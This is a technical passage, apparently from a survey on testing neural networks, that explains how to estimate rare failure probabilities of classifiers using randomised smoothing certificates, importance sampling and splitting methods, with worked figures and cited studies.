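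The rate of one kind of failure does not indicate how close another kind is. With noise of σ = 0.08, the model classified a photograph of a panda as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, for which the formula predicts a failure at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds for any boundary shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction p < ½ of the noisy inputs fail, then at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a failure. A flat boundary attains this limit, and any other shape puts failures at least as close. However, the theorem doesn't bound the distance from the original input x₀ to a failure. A model that fails on every input farther than R from x₀, and on no others, fails on about half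 of all draws, although the nearest failure to x₀ is at distance R.

Similar theorems show that for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier that makes some errors has many points close to an error. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), these theorems are a warning about geometry and probably do not explain failures on real images by themselves, because real images may occupy a much more structured set.

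The two kinds of robustness do not always go together. In one MNIST network, better worst-case robustness came with a much higher failure probability under random noise. Adversarial training had made the network resistant to small changes in every pixel, apparently because it learned to round pixel values to black or white. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. When the noise was random black specks, its accuracy was 28%, compared with 81% for the ordinary network.

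The evidence also conflicts on whether training with random noise moves nearby failures farther from the input. Ford and colleagues report a moderate improvement. Sutton and colleagues found that even large random perturbations during training barely reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images vulnerable to attack and substantially lowered accuracy.

### How far off the flat formula can be

Sutton and colleagues looked for rarer failures, which allows a harder test. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median case, an attack fooled the network on about 90% of the test images. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a larger ball around each vulnerable image and recorded whether any caused an error.

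| Radius of the ball, relative to the smallest attack found | CIFAR-10 test images with at least one random failure |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

The attack was far more efficient than random sampling, as the theory predicts. But if the boundaries were flat and the attack had found the nearest failures, random draws from the largest ball should have succeeded on at most 0.02% of images. On two ImageNet networks, random draws at ten times the attack distance succeeded on 1.4% and 2.5% of vulnerable images. If the boundaries were flat, they would have succeeded on almost none.

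Part of the excess may arise because the attack overestimates the distance to the nearest failure. If that failure were at 60% of the distance the attack found, a set of 2,000 draws from the largest CIFAR-10 ball would include at least one failure more than half the time. Boundaries that bend towards the image would have a similar effect. Either way, a tester cannot trust the tiny probability that the formula gives for an attack's distance.

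### Distances differ between inputs

The distance to a model's nearest failure varies from input to input. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured these distances with a complete verifier, a program that proves whether a failure exists within a given radius of an input. They used binary search to narrow down the largest safe radius for each image, with distance defined as the largest change in any pixel.

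For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, the safe radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The radii did not differ significantly between training and test images. After adversarial training, most of the distributions were no longer log-normal. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give precise distributions.

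A modest increase in the distance to the boundary makes failures much rarer among random samples. Under the flat formula, the failure probability is about one in 700 for a boundary at 3σ and one in a billion for a boundary at 6σ. This helps explain why Wang, Webb and Rainforth observed that a few fragile inputs usually dominate the average failure probability over a dataset.

The dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class may also affect the distance to the nearest failure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) starts from random images and searches for the closest point in such a region. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the most. The relationship also held for inputs with over 150,000 dimensions.

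### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can provide a worst-case guarantee if the tester changes the model. *Randomised smoothing* replaces a classifier with a version that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. A bank using it would decide each application by a vote over noisy copies of its data.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before the vote can change. Let p_A be the probability that the original model gives the winning answer under noise. If p_A is above one half, no change with a straight-line length below

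$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the averaged decision. If noisy copies of an application win approval 99% of the time, for example, the guarantee extends to 2.33σ.

The proof again uses a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, because a model with that boundary is the easiest to overturn of all those that give the winning answer with probability p_A. Moving the input a distance s towards the boundary lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which reaches one half at s = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any other such model, a move of the same size leaves the winning probability at least as high. A tester who knows only p_A cannot prove a larger radius.

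Averaging limits how quickly the winning class's probability can change, even if the original model's output jumps abruptly. This gives the kind of smoothness bound that an exhaustive test needs, so an accurate measurement at one point can cover a whole ball around it. The guarantee applies only to the averaged model, and the original model may still fail right next to x₀.

Sutton and colleagues object that methods that certify robustness by adding random noise may need exponentially many draws to find even one failure. The objection is sound when the goal is to find the original model's nearest failure. A smoothing certificate, however, requires only good evidence that the winning answer is common under the noise, which testers can gather without observing a failure.

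### What the number of draws allows

The tester has to estimate p_A from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the winning answer and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 draws give that answer, the lower bound is 0.999931, which leaves a failure probability of up to 0.000069. Putting this bound into the formula for p_A gives a radius of about 3.8σ, the largest this test can certify.

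| Radius to certify | Draws needed if every one agrees |
|---|---|
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

None of these numbers depends on the number of features. A larger σ extends the radius without requiring more draws, but it makes classification harder. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25. It classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified out to that radius. For a radius of 3, the best choice was σ = 1, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%. A radius of 1 is large enough to include a change of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixel values, on the usual 0–255 scale.

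Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 such images would take more than 1,500 hours of GPU time, and proposes training a second network to predict the noise-averaged answer. A one-time calibration then turns this network's predictions into radii with a high-probability guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also aims to reduce the heavy computation that sampling requires.

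### Limits for changes to every feature

Dimension matters again when the tester measures a change by the largest shift in any one feature, known as the *maximum norm*. An attacker who may shift all d features by ε can make a change of straight-line length ε√d, so a smoothing certificate for a straight-line radius shrinks by a factor of √d when expressed as a shift per feature. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws that all agree, the largest certifiable shift is about 4.4 steps on the 0–255 scale for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.6 of a step for an ImageNet image.

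Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that changing the shape of the noise does not remove this factor, as long as each feature receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution. Their proof considers a model whose output depends only on the sum of all the features. Noise gives that sum a standard deviation of σ√d, while a shift of ε in every feature moves it by εd, so a shift of a few times σ/√d in each feature is enough to overturn the vote.

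Some noise distributions give even smaller certifiable shifts. With uniform noise between −b and b in each feature, the certifiable shift is always below 2b/d. For the credit model's noise, where b is 0.05 and d is 30, this limit is 0.0033 per feature. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation can certify a shift of up to 0.020 per feature with 100,000 draws.

A larger σ could in principle make up for the loss. Cohen and colleagues argue that a higher-resolution copy of the same picture tolerates more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat the same information. If σ can grow in proportion to √d, the certified shift per feature stays constant. Kumar and colleagues found that certificates grew with resolution when they compared CIFAR-10 at 8, 16 and 32 pixels across. But between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at the same σ, the straight-line radius barely grew, so the certified shift per feature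 fell almost as fast as 1/√d. Datasets with larger pictures usually involve harder tasks, which require the extra information.

For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, the bound on the straight-line radius cited in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does not shrink as the dimension d grows. The paper concludes from the bound's factor of 1/√d that the radius diminishes with d. But the bound multiplies that factor by a noise length, which grows as σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the dependence on d cancels, in agreement with Cohen and colleagues' formula.

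Kumar and colleagues' limits also apply only to certificates based on the probabilities of the two most common answers, so a tester who knows more about the model can certify a larger radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a Lipschitz bound on the original model's score. The worst-case model must then change gradually from one answer to the other, which makes the certified radius at least as large as before. A bank with only black-box access to a vendor's credit model would have to accept the Lipschitz bound without checking it.

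## Theory: what importance sampling gains and loses in high dimension

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes 10⁸ plain Monte Carlo draws. Importance sampling can reduce that to a few hundred, even when the input is a photograph with thousands of pixel values. The saving depends on the *proposal distribution*, which the tester samples from instead of the perturbation distribution. A slightly wrong proposal can make the estimate worthless, and this risk grows with the number of features.

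### The estimator and its ideal proposal

Let q be the density of the perturbation distribution and g the density of the proposal. The *weight* of an input is w(x) = q(x)/g(x). The tester draws N inputs from g and averages the weights of those that fail, counting each pass as zero:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}\, w(x_i)$$

The average value of each term is

$$\int \mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\,\frac{q(x)}{g(x)}\, g(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\, q(x)\,dx = p$$

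The proposal density cancels in the expectation, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that can produce every failing input that q can produce. Unbiasedness doesn't guarantee that a single run is accurate, because the average may depend on very large weights that almost never occur.

The *relative second moment* M is a better guide. It is the average of one term's square, divided by p². The expected squared relative error of an estimate from N draws is (M − 1)/N. Under plain Monte Carlo, every weight is 1, so M = 1/p.

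The smallest possible value of M is 1, which the tester can reach only by drawing from q restricted to the failure region, where the restricted distribution has density q(x)/p. Every draw is then a failure with weight p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But the tester cannot compute that weight without already knowing p, so in practice importance sampling approximates this distribution.

The credit model that refuses only when all 30 features move the harmful way shows how good the approximation has to be. Suppose the proposal raises the probability of a large enough harmful move from 0.1 to a for every feature. Each feature contributes a factor of 1/a to M, so M falls from 10³⁰ to about 24 when a = 0.9, but only to about 10⁹ when a = 0.5.

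### Moving the noise to the nearest failure

The example is again a flat decision boundary with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every feature. If the failure probability p is one in a million, the nearest failure is β = 4.75 standard deviations from the original input. The simplest proposal keeps the same noise but centres it on the nearest failure, so half of all draws fail.

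Let t be a draw's position along the line from the original input to the nearest failure, in units of σ. The two densities differ only along this line, so the other d − 1 directions cancel from the weight:

$$w = e^{\beta^2/2 - \beta t}$$

At the boundary, where t = β, the weight is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and it shrinks further inside the failure region. No failing draw can therefore dominate the estimate. The relative second moment is a special case of a formula that Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, prove for shifted Gaussian noise:

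$$M = \frac{e^{\beta^2}\,\Phi(-2\beta)}{\Phi(-\beta)^2} \approx 6.4$$

Plain Monte Carlo has M = 10⁶. The shift reduces the number of draws needed for a 10% error from 10⁸ to about 540, whether the input has 30 features or 150,528. It also works well for much rarer failures, with M still only about 38 at p = 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The 540 draws do not include the computation needed to find the nearest failure. If the boundary is flat and the tester has white-box access, one gradient gives the direction. For a real network, the tester has to search, for example with an adversarial attack, and the search may stop at a failure that is not the nearest.

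### Small changes to every feature

Testers may be tempted to make failures more common by using stronger noise, which requires no search. Suppose the proposal multiplies the standard deviation of every feature by s. The average squared weight over all draws is then

$$\left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2s^2-1}}\right)^{d}$$

For s = 1.1, the factor in brackets is only 1.0154, but the formula multiplies by it once per feature. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Here it is N divided by the average squared weight.

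| Features | Average squared weight after widening the noise by 10% | Effective size of a million draws |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6 | 630,000 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 220,000 |
| 784 | 160,000 | 6 |
| 3,072 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | far below 1 |

In high dimension, importance sampling can lead to *weight collapse*. With 3,072 features, the weights average 1, but a typical draw has a weight of about 10⁻¹³, because the average depends on draws with very large weights that are almost never seen.

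The same factor affects a failure test. If failure depends on only one direction, widening the noise in the other d − 1 directions multiplies M by 1.0154 for each direction without making failure more likely. A large change in the one direction that matters can increase M far less than a small change in all of them.

*Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (Siu-Kui Au and James Beck, 2003), a structural engineering study, found that for Gaussian inputs, proposals centred on the most likely failures remain applicable in high dimension if their covariance, meaning their spread and correlations, stays close to that of the original noise. The shift to the nearest failure meets this condition exactly because it leaves the covariance unchanged. Other proposals must match the original covariance much more closely as features are added. A 1% error in every standard deviation multiplies the average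 squared weight by 1.8 for a CIFAR-10 image and by about 5 × 10¹² for an ImageNet image.

Au and Beck also concluded that proposals built around randomly sampled failures are generally not applicable in high dimension. Lambros Katafygiotis and Konstantin Zuev explained such results geometrically in *Geometric Insight into the Challenges of Solving High-Dimensional Reliability Problems* (2008). Almost all randomly drawn failures, like other Gaussian draws, lie in a thin shell whose radius is the typical noise length, σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that length is about 55σ, whereas the nearest failure in the flat example is 4.75σ away.

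Noise centred on a random failure therefore lands mostly at a distance of about σ√(2d), outside the shell that contains nearly all the failure probability. Even with the 30 features of the credit model, centring the noise there instead of on the nearest failure multiplies M by about e²⁹, or 4 × 10¹². Widening the noise also puts most draws too far out. With 3,072 features, fewer than one in 10¹² widened draws is as short as a typical original draw.

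### How many draws a proposal needs

The relative second moment gives a number of draws that is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, instead base the number on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D, which measures how far the proposal is from the ideal one. D is the average of log(w/p) over failing inputs drawn from the original distribution. An ideal proposal has w = p throughout the failure region, so D = 0.

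They prove that about e^D draws are necessary and sufficient to estimate p with small relative error. More precisely, if the logarithm of the weight typically varies by s among failing inputs, the number of draws is sufficient when its logarithm is D plus a few multiples of s, and too small when its logarithm is D minus a few multiples of s. Under plain Monte Carlo, e^D is 1/p, as expected.

For the flat boundary with p = 10⁻⁶, both measures show the effect of shifting the noise by the right distance in the wrong direction.

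| Angle between the shift and the nearest failure | Relative second moment M | e^D |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6.4 | 5 |
| 10° | 13 | 7 |
| 30° | 2,400 | 115 |
| 45° | 1.6 million | 4,800 |
| 90° | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |

Plain Monte Carlo scores a million on both measures. Shifting the sampling distribution at right angles to the nearest failure is far worse than not shifting it, and in high dimension a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction of that failure.

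At 45°, the shift is slightly worse than plain Monte Carlo when judged by its second moment, but judged by e^D it would need about 200 times fewer draws. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show that, as failures become rarer or the number of dimensions grows, the estimate converges to the truth if and only if w/p at a random failing input becomes negligible compared with the number of draws.

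In the 45° case, w/p varies by a factor of about 30 either side of 4,800. About a sixth of the failure probability lies where w/p exceeds 150,000, and a test with 150,000 draws will usually miss that part completely. The tester therefore gets little of the apparent 200-fold saving if they need an accurate estimate, but more of it if the right order of magnitude is enough.

### Refinements from late 2026

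Beh and colleagues also studied the Gaussian proposal with the lowest possible D, which matches the mean and covariance of the failing inputs. For a flat boundary, its D stays bounded however rare failure becomes, and e^D is about 1.5. Plain Monte Carlo needs many more than 1/p draws to converge, but this proposal converges as long as the number of draws keeps growing, however slowly, as failure becomes rarer.

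Yet for a rare failure, the same proposal gives an estimator with an infinite second moment. At p = 10⁻⁶, the proposal's variance in the direction of the boundary is only 3.5% of the original noise variance. Its density therefore falls off much faster than q, and the weights of failures far beyond the boundary have no upper bound. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work. They leave open whether the gain extends to failure regions of other shapes.

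*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) proves that the relative error of the plain shift grows in proportion to ε^(−1/4) as the noise variance ε shrinks. The error grows because the failures that matter lie in an increasingly thin layer just beyond the boundary, while the shifted draws spread much more widely, so a shrinking share of them contributes.

Their first remedy is a *control variate*. The tester approximates the true boundary with a quadratic one, whose failure probability has a known formula, and uses the same draws to estimate both failure probabilities. The tester can then calculate the error in the estimate for the quadratic boundary and use it to cancel part of the error in the estimate for the true one. This keeps the relative error bounded. Their second remedy is a new proposal that follows the curvature of the boundary and concentrates draws in the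 thin layer beyond it. Its relative error falls towards zero as failures become rarer. Both proofs exclude draws in extreme or distant regions.

Li and colleagues tested these methods on a small random dynamical system simulated over 2,000 time steps, with 4,000 Gaussian inputs in total. They estimated probabilities from 0.19 down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³, using 100,000 simulations for each. The results agreed with the theory, so these methods can handle thousands of inputs when the geometry is favourable.

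The methods require gradients, a single nearest failure and a boundary that is smooth around it. The proofs assume a function with three continuous derivatives, which rules out networks built from *ReLU* units. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the score has kinks. Li and colleagues also warn that a single dominant failure is hard to verify in high dimension, and that without one the plain shift can have a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo.

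### Why a stable estimate can be wrong

A tester does not know p, M or D, and has to judge the estimate from the sampled weights. The usual check is to estimate the variance from the same draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a number of draws, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance, but some problems need far more draws for an accurate estimate. Their bound on this number is extremely large for realistic tolerances, so the theorem matters more in principle than in practice.

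They also give a practical example in which the proposal counts heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, and the tester reweights the counts to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the total probability, which is exactly 1. From one draw up to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, which falsely suggested that the estimate had converged. A fair coin gives 70 or more heads only about four times in 100,000, so a short run mostly produces small weights that differ little from one another.

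Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking what share of the total weight comes from the largest weight. If that share averages more than about 1% over repeated runs, the test needs more draws. This check worked much better in the coin example, but it can fail. For example, if the draws come uniformly from a million points, and the target distribution puts about half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly, a run of 1,000 draws misses that point 99.9% of the time. When it does, all the weights are equal, so the largest is 0.1% of the total and the effective sample size computed from the weights is 1,000, the maximum, even though the estimate is about half the true value.

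A separate region of failures that the proposal rarely reaches has the same effect. This can happen even when many draws fail. Beh and colleagues show that the number of failing draws can grow without limit while the estimate does not converge.

### A corner instead of a flat boundary

The shift works so well on a flat boundary because half the shifted draws fail. Bai, Dieker and Lam examine a failure region shaped like a corner, where every feature must exceed its own threshold. The most likely failure is the tip of the corner. A draw from noise centred there exceeds each threshold half the time, so if the features are independent, it exceeds all d thresholds with probability only 2⁻ᵈ.

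Researchers usually judge such a proposal by *asymptotic optimality*. They let a rarity parameter γ grow, which makes failures exponentially rarer, and check whether the logarithm of the average squared term, divided by the logarithm of p, approaches 2, the largest value an unbiased method can reach. This is equivalent to requiring that M grow more slowly than any exponential function of γ.

For any fixed number of features, the corner proposal passes. But M grows as γ^(d/2), which is γ¹⁰ for 20 features. For independent features with equal thresholds, the formula of Bai and colleagues gives the following values at d = 20:

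| Threshold in each feature | Failure probability | Relative second moment M | Ratio of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁷ | 1.51 |
| 3 standard deviations | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 7 × 10¹² | 1.78 |
| 10 standard deviations | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶³ | 10²² | 1.95 |

The ratio moves steadily towards its ideal value of 2 while the number of draws needed increases. In the first row, importance sampling reduces M from 10¹⁶ under plain Monte Carlo to 6 × 10⁷, but reaching a 10% error still takes about 6 billion draws.

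Adding features at a fixed threshold is even worse. With thresholds at one standard deviation, each extra feature multiplies M by about 2.5, so going from 20 to 30 features multiplies it by about 8,000. If d grows, the proposal can also fail the optimality test.

Moving the noise further into the corner hardly helps. Centring each feature on its average failing value, about 1.5 standard deviations, only reduces M from 6 × 10⁷ to about 3 × 10⁷. The spread also has to change, so that nearly every draw clears every threshold. This was easy in the credit example with a = 0.9 because the tester knew the thresholds and the features were independent, but a tester is not given a list of thresholds for a neural network.

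### Several separate failure pockets

A neural network may fail in several directions. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses one shifted proposal for each *dominating point*. The first dominating point is the most likely failing input. The tester draws a flat surface through it and sets aside everything beyond that surface. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the surface is at right angles to the line from the centre of the noise to the point. The most likely remaining failure becomes the next dominating point, and the process repeats until no failures remain. To sample from the final proposal, the tester picks one of these points at random and adds noise around it.

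Finding each dominating point is an optimisation problem. For a ReLU network or a random forest, the tester can write it as a *mixed-integer program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record, for example, whether each ReLU unit is on or off. The proposal built from these points is asymptotically optimal, but there can be a huge number of them.

Leaving out some failure regions can greatly increase the variance. Suppose a one-dimensional model fails when the noise is above 4 standard deviations or below −8, and the tester shifts the noise's mean to 4. The lower region contains about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total failure probability, but it raises M from 5.5 to 3 × 10¹¹, compared with about 32,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

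But this damage comes from draws that almost never happen. The shifted noise reaches the lower pocket about twice in 10³³ draws, and any realistic test gives an accurate answer without it. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes checking directly whether the estimate is close to p with high probability. It proves that, as failures become rarer, a shift to the single most likely failure meets this criterion if there are finitely many dominating points, one is strictly more likely than the rest, and the number of draws does not grow exponentially.

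They tried this on a small ReLU network that classified MNIST digits with about 95% accuracy, adding Gaussian noise to all 784 pixels of one image. A week of computation found the first 100 dominating points, and there may have been many more. Proposals with 1 to 41 points gave nearly identical estimates from 100,000 draws. These estimates agreed with those from 10 million plain Monte Carlo draws at the noise levels where plain Monte Carlo found enough failures to compare. Adding points tended to widen the confidence interval because it left fewer draws for the failures that mattered most.

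The result is encouraging, but it concerns one image and one small network. The theorem also describes a limit in which the most likely failure outweighs all others, and a real test may be far from that limit. If one flat-edged pocket has a failure probability of one in a million, a second pocket 5% further away still has 30% of that probability. Fifty pockets like the second would together have 15 times the first one's probability, and a single shift would miss nearly all of it. Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close to CIFAR-10 images in all 50 perpendicular directions they searched, so having many pockets is a serious possibility, although those directions need not lead to separate ones.

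Bai and colleagues offer their criterion as a complement to variance-based criteria, which they consider safer when a tester can find all the dominating points. The direction of the error matters most to an auditor, because missing a pocket of failures usually makes the model look safer than it is.

### Learning a proposal in a few directions

With only black-box access, a tester has to infer a good proposal from the failures. The *cross-entropy method* does this in stages. The tester relaxes the definition of failure until failures are common, fits a proposal to the draws that meet the relaxed definition, then tightens the definition and repeats. In each fit, the tester tries to minimise the same divergence D that determines the number of draws needed.

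Fitting the sampling distribution becomes harder as features are added. For the flat boundary with p = 10⁻⁶, the simplest approach is to average a set of random failing inputs and shift the noise towards that average. This takes about 38 failures to come within 10° of the right direction with 30 features, and about 4,000 for a CIFAR-10 image. Fitting a full covariance matrix is even harder, because the number of entries grows with the square of d.

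The remedy is to change the proposal in only a few directions. In their experiment with 4,000 inputs, Li and colleagues adjusted a cross-entropy proposal within eight well-chosen directions, and its relative error stayed roughly constant as failures became rarer. The method occasionally produced large outliers, so they reported the median of 20 repetitions.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) learns the directions from the draws. Its proposal is a mixture of eight Gaussians, each with its own variances and correlations in eight learned directions and a single common variance in all the others. The paper compares this with a mixture of eight Gaussians with full covariance matrices. At 202 dimensions, those matrices together contain about 164,000 distinct numbers, and each stage fits them to roughly 2,000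 selected draws.

The tests covered a mathematical function with four flat failure boundaries, a vibrating mechanical system, and a simulated F-16 whose collision-avoidance system must pull it out of a dive despite drifting sensors. Failure probabilities ranged from 6 to 10 in 10,000. The next table gives the average error of the cross-entropy estimates over 50 trials.

| System | Dimensions | Full covariance | Eight directions per component |
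|---|---|---|---|
| Four flat boundaries | 40 | 99.7% too low | 2.4% too low |
| Four flat boundaries | 60 | 99.9% too low | 0.1% too high |
| Vibrating system | 100 | 99.9% too low | 1.2% too low |
| Vibrating system | 200 | 99.9% too low | 0.4% too high |
| F-16 | 202 | 99.9% too low | 49% too low |

Weight collapse can make wrong estimates look reliable. The full-covariance estimates barely changed from trial to trial, but they were almost entirely wrong. On the F-16, the full-covariance proposals also found only aerodynamic stalls, while the low-rank proposals found both stalls and crashes into the ground.

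Plain Monte Carlo is a useful benchmark here because these failures are not very rare. The low-rank method used 30,000 draws on each of the first four problems, and its estimates varied by only 2 to 3% between trials. The same number of plain draws would give a relative error of about 19%. On the F-16, Kruse and colleagues used an average of 69,000 draws. The low-rank estimates averaged half the true value, and they varied around that average by about 62% of the true value. Counting failures in 69,000 plain draws would have given a relative error of about 15%.

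## Experiments on image classifiers and other small networks

*Splitting* estimates a small failure probability as a product of larger ones. It gives every draw the same weight, so it avoids the weight collapse that unequal weights can cause in importance sampling. On small networks, testers can compare its estimates with formal verification or with billions of plain Monte Carlo draws.

### How splitting works

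Splitting needs the score s(x), which is zero or above when the model fails and otherwise shows how close it came. The tester works in rounds:

1. Draw N inputs from the perturbation distribution, run the model on each and rank them by score.
2. Keep the top tenth. The lowest score among them becomes the first *level*, L₁.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy many times with a *Markov chain*, a random walk in which each position depends only on the one before. The chain rejects any step that takes the score below L₁.
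5. Rank the moved inputs, keep the top tenth to set a higher level L₂, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The copies start as duplicates, so the moves have to spread them out again. With a suitable rule for accepting steps, a long enough chain ends at a fresh draw from the perturbation distribution, restricted to inputs that score at least L₁. The share of these inputs that also reach L₂ estimates a conditional probability, and the failure probability is the product of all the shares:

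$$p = P(s \ge L_1)\; P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\cdots P(s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

Every factor except perhaps the last is about one tenth, so six rounds reach one in a million.

The credit model refuses an application only when all 30 features move in the harmful direction by more than 0.04. Suppose the score rises with the smallest of the 30 harmful moves, counting helpful moves as negative. The first level then requires that no feature move more than 0.043 in the helpful direction, which a tenth of all draws satisfy. Each later level is stricter, and the thirtieth reaches the failure region, which has probability 10⁻³⁰. A bank that sees only the vendor's decisions cannot use this method, because it has no way to rank the approved applications.

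Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951, in a study of particle transmission. Engineers call one version *subset simulation*, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). They demonstrated it on a vibrating oscillator and a five-storey building in an earthquake, and described it as robust to the number of uncertain parameters.

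### What it costs

With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample, each round takes 10⁷ model runs. If the chains produced perfect, independent samples at every level, each round would add 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009 to the squared relative error. The next table compares this ideal case with plain Monte Carlo.

| Failure probability | Rounds | Relative error of splitting | Model runs for splitting | Plain draws for the same accuracy |
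|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 5% | 3 × 10⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 7% | 6 × 10⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 10% | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10¹³ |

At these settings, plain Monte Carlo needs fewer runs than splitting for any failure more common than about one in 260,000. At one in a million, splitting needs a third as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. The gap grows quickly for rarer failures, because each further tenfold drop in the failure rate adds 10⁷ runs to splitting but multiplies the number for plain Monte Carlo by almost ten.

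Webb and colleagues cite a proof by Charles-Edouard Bréhier, Tony Lelièvre and Mathias Rousset that adaptive splitting is unbiased. The proof assumes perfect sampling at every level and a score whose distribution is continuous. In practice the sampling is imperfect, because the chains run for a limited time and start from copies of one another.

### What dimension does to the moves

The number of features, d, does not appear in the table, but it can change how many moves each round needs. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every feature, and the chain proposes random steps of about 0.1σ per feature. Even before checking the score, the chain must reject some steps to keep the noise distribution correct. It accepts about 78% of them with 30 features but only about 0.6% with the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, because in high dimension a random step nearly always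 makes the noise vector longer, and longer noise is much less probable.

The tester has to shrink the step size in proportion to 1/√d to keep the acceptance rate steady. A random walk with steps half as long needs four times as many to cover the same distance, so the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to d.

A different kind of step avoids this penalty. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use one from earlier work by Arnaud Guyader and colleagues. If z is the current noise in units of σ and n is a fresh Gaussian draw, the proposed noise is

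$$z' = \frac{z + h\,n}{\sqrt{1+h^2}}$$

where h sets the size of the step. The denominator shrinks the result just enough to keep the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the chain rejects a step only if the score falls below the level. For uniform noise, the tester applies the same step to Gaussian numbers and converts each one into a uniform number.

If the decision boundary is flat, the score depends on a single direction, and z′ behaves along that direction exactly as it would in one dimension. The number of moves needed is then the same for 30 features as for 150,528. If the boundary bends in many directions, a step can lower the score in any of them, and a fixed number of moves may not be enough. The effective dimension therefore matters more than d, provided the tester picks the right kind of step.

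### The first tests on neural networks

Webb and colleagues brought splitting to neural-network testing because they considered importance sampling unsuitable for high-dimensional inputs. They started with a network that uses only six inputs to predict whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network can violate 172 of the 500 properties supplied with it and cannot violate the other 328.

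Splitting, with 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves, found a violation of all 172 properties and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ draws missed 8 of the 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain Monte Carlo. For the eight missed properties, plain Monte Carlo still gave a correct upper bound, since 10¹⁰ draws without a violation put the failure probability below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

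For violations more common than about 3 in 10 million, the splitting estimates were close to the accurate probabilities from the plain draws. For the rarest violations, verification confirms only that a failing input exists, so it would not have caught an estimate of 10⁻¹² that should have been 10⁻¹⁰.

The experiments also showed that imperfect moves can matter more than the number of samples. Keeping the top half of the samples instead of the top tenth introduced a bias, which was larger for rarer failures, although in theory it reduces the variance. Keeping half takes about 20 rounds instead of 6 to reach a probability of one in a million, which probably gives the errors of imperfect moves more chances to build up. Raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference.

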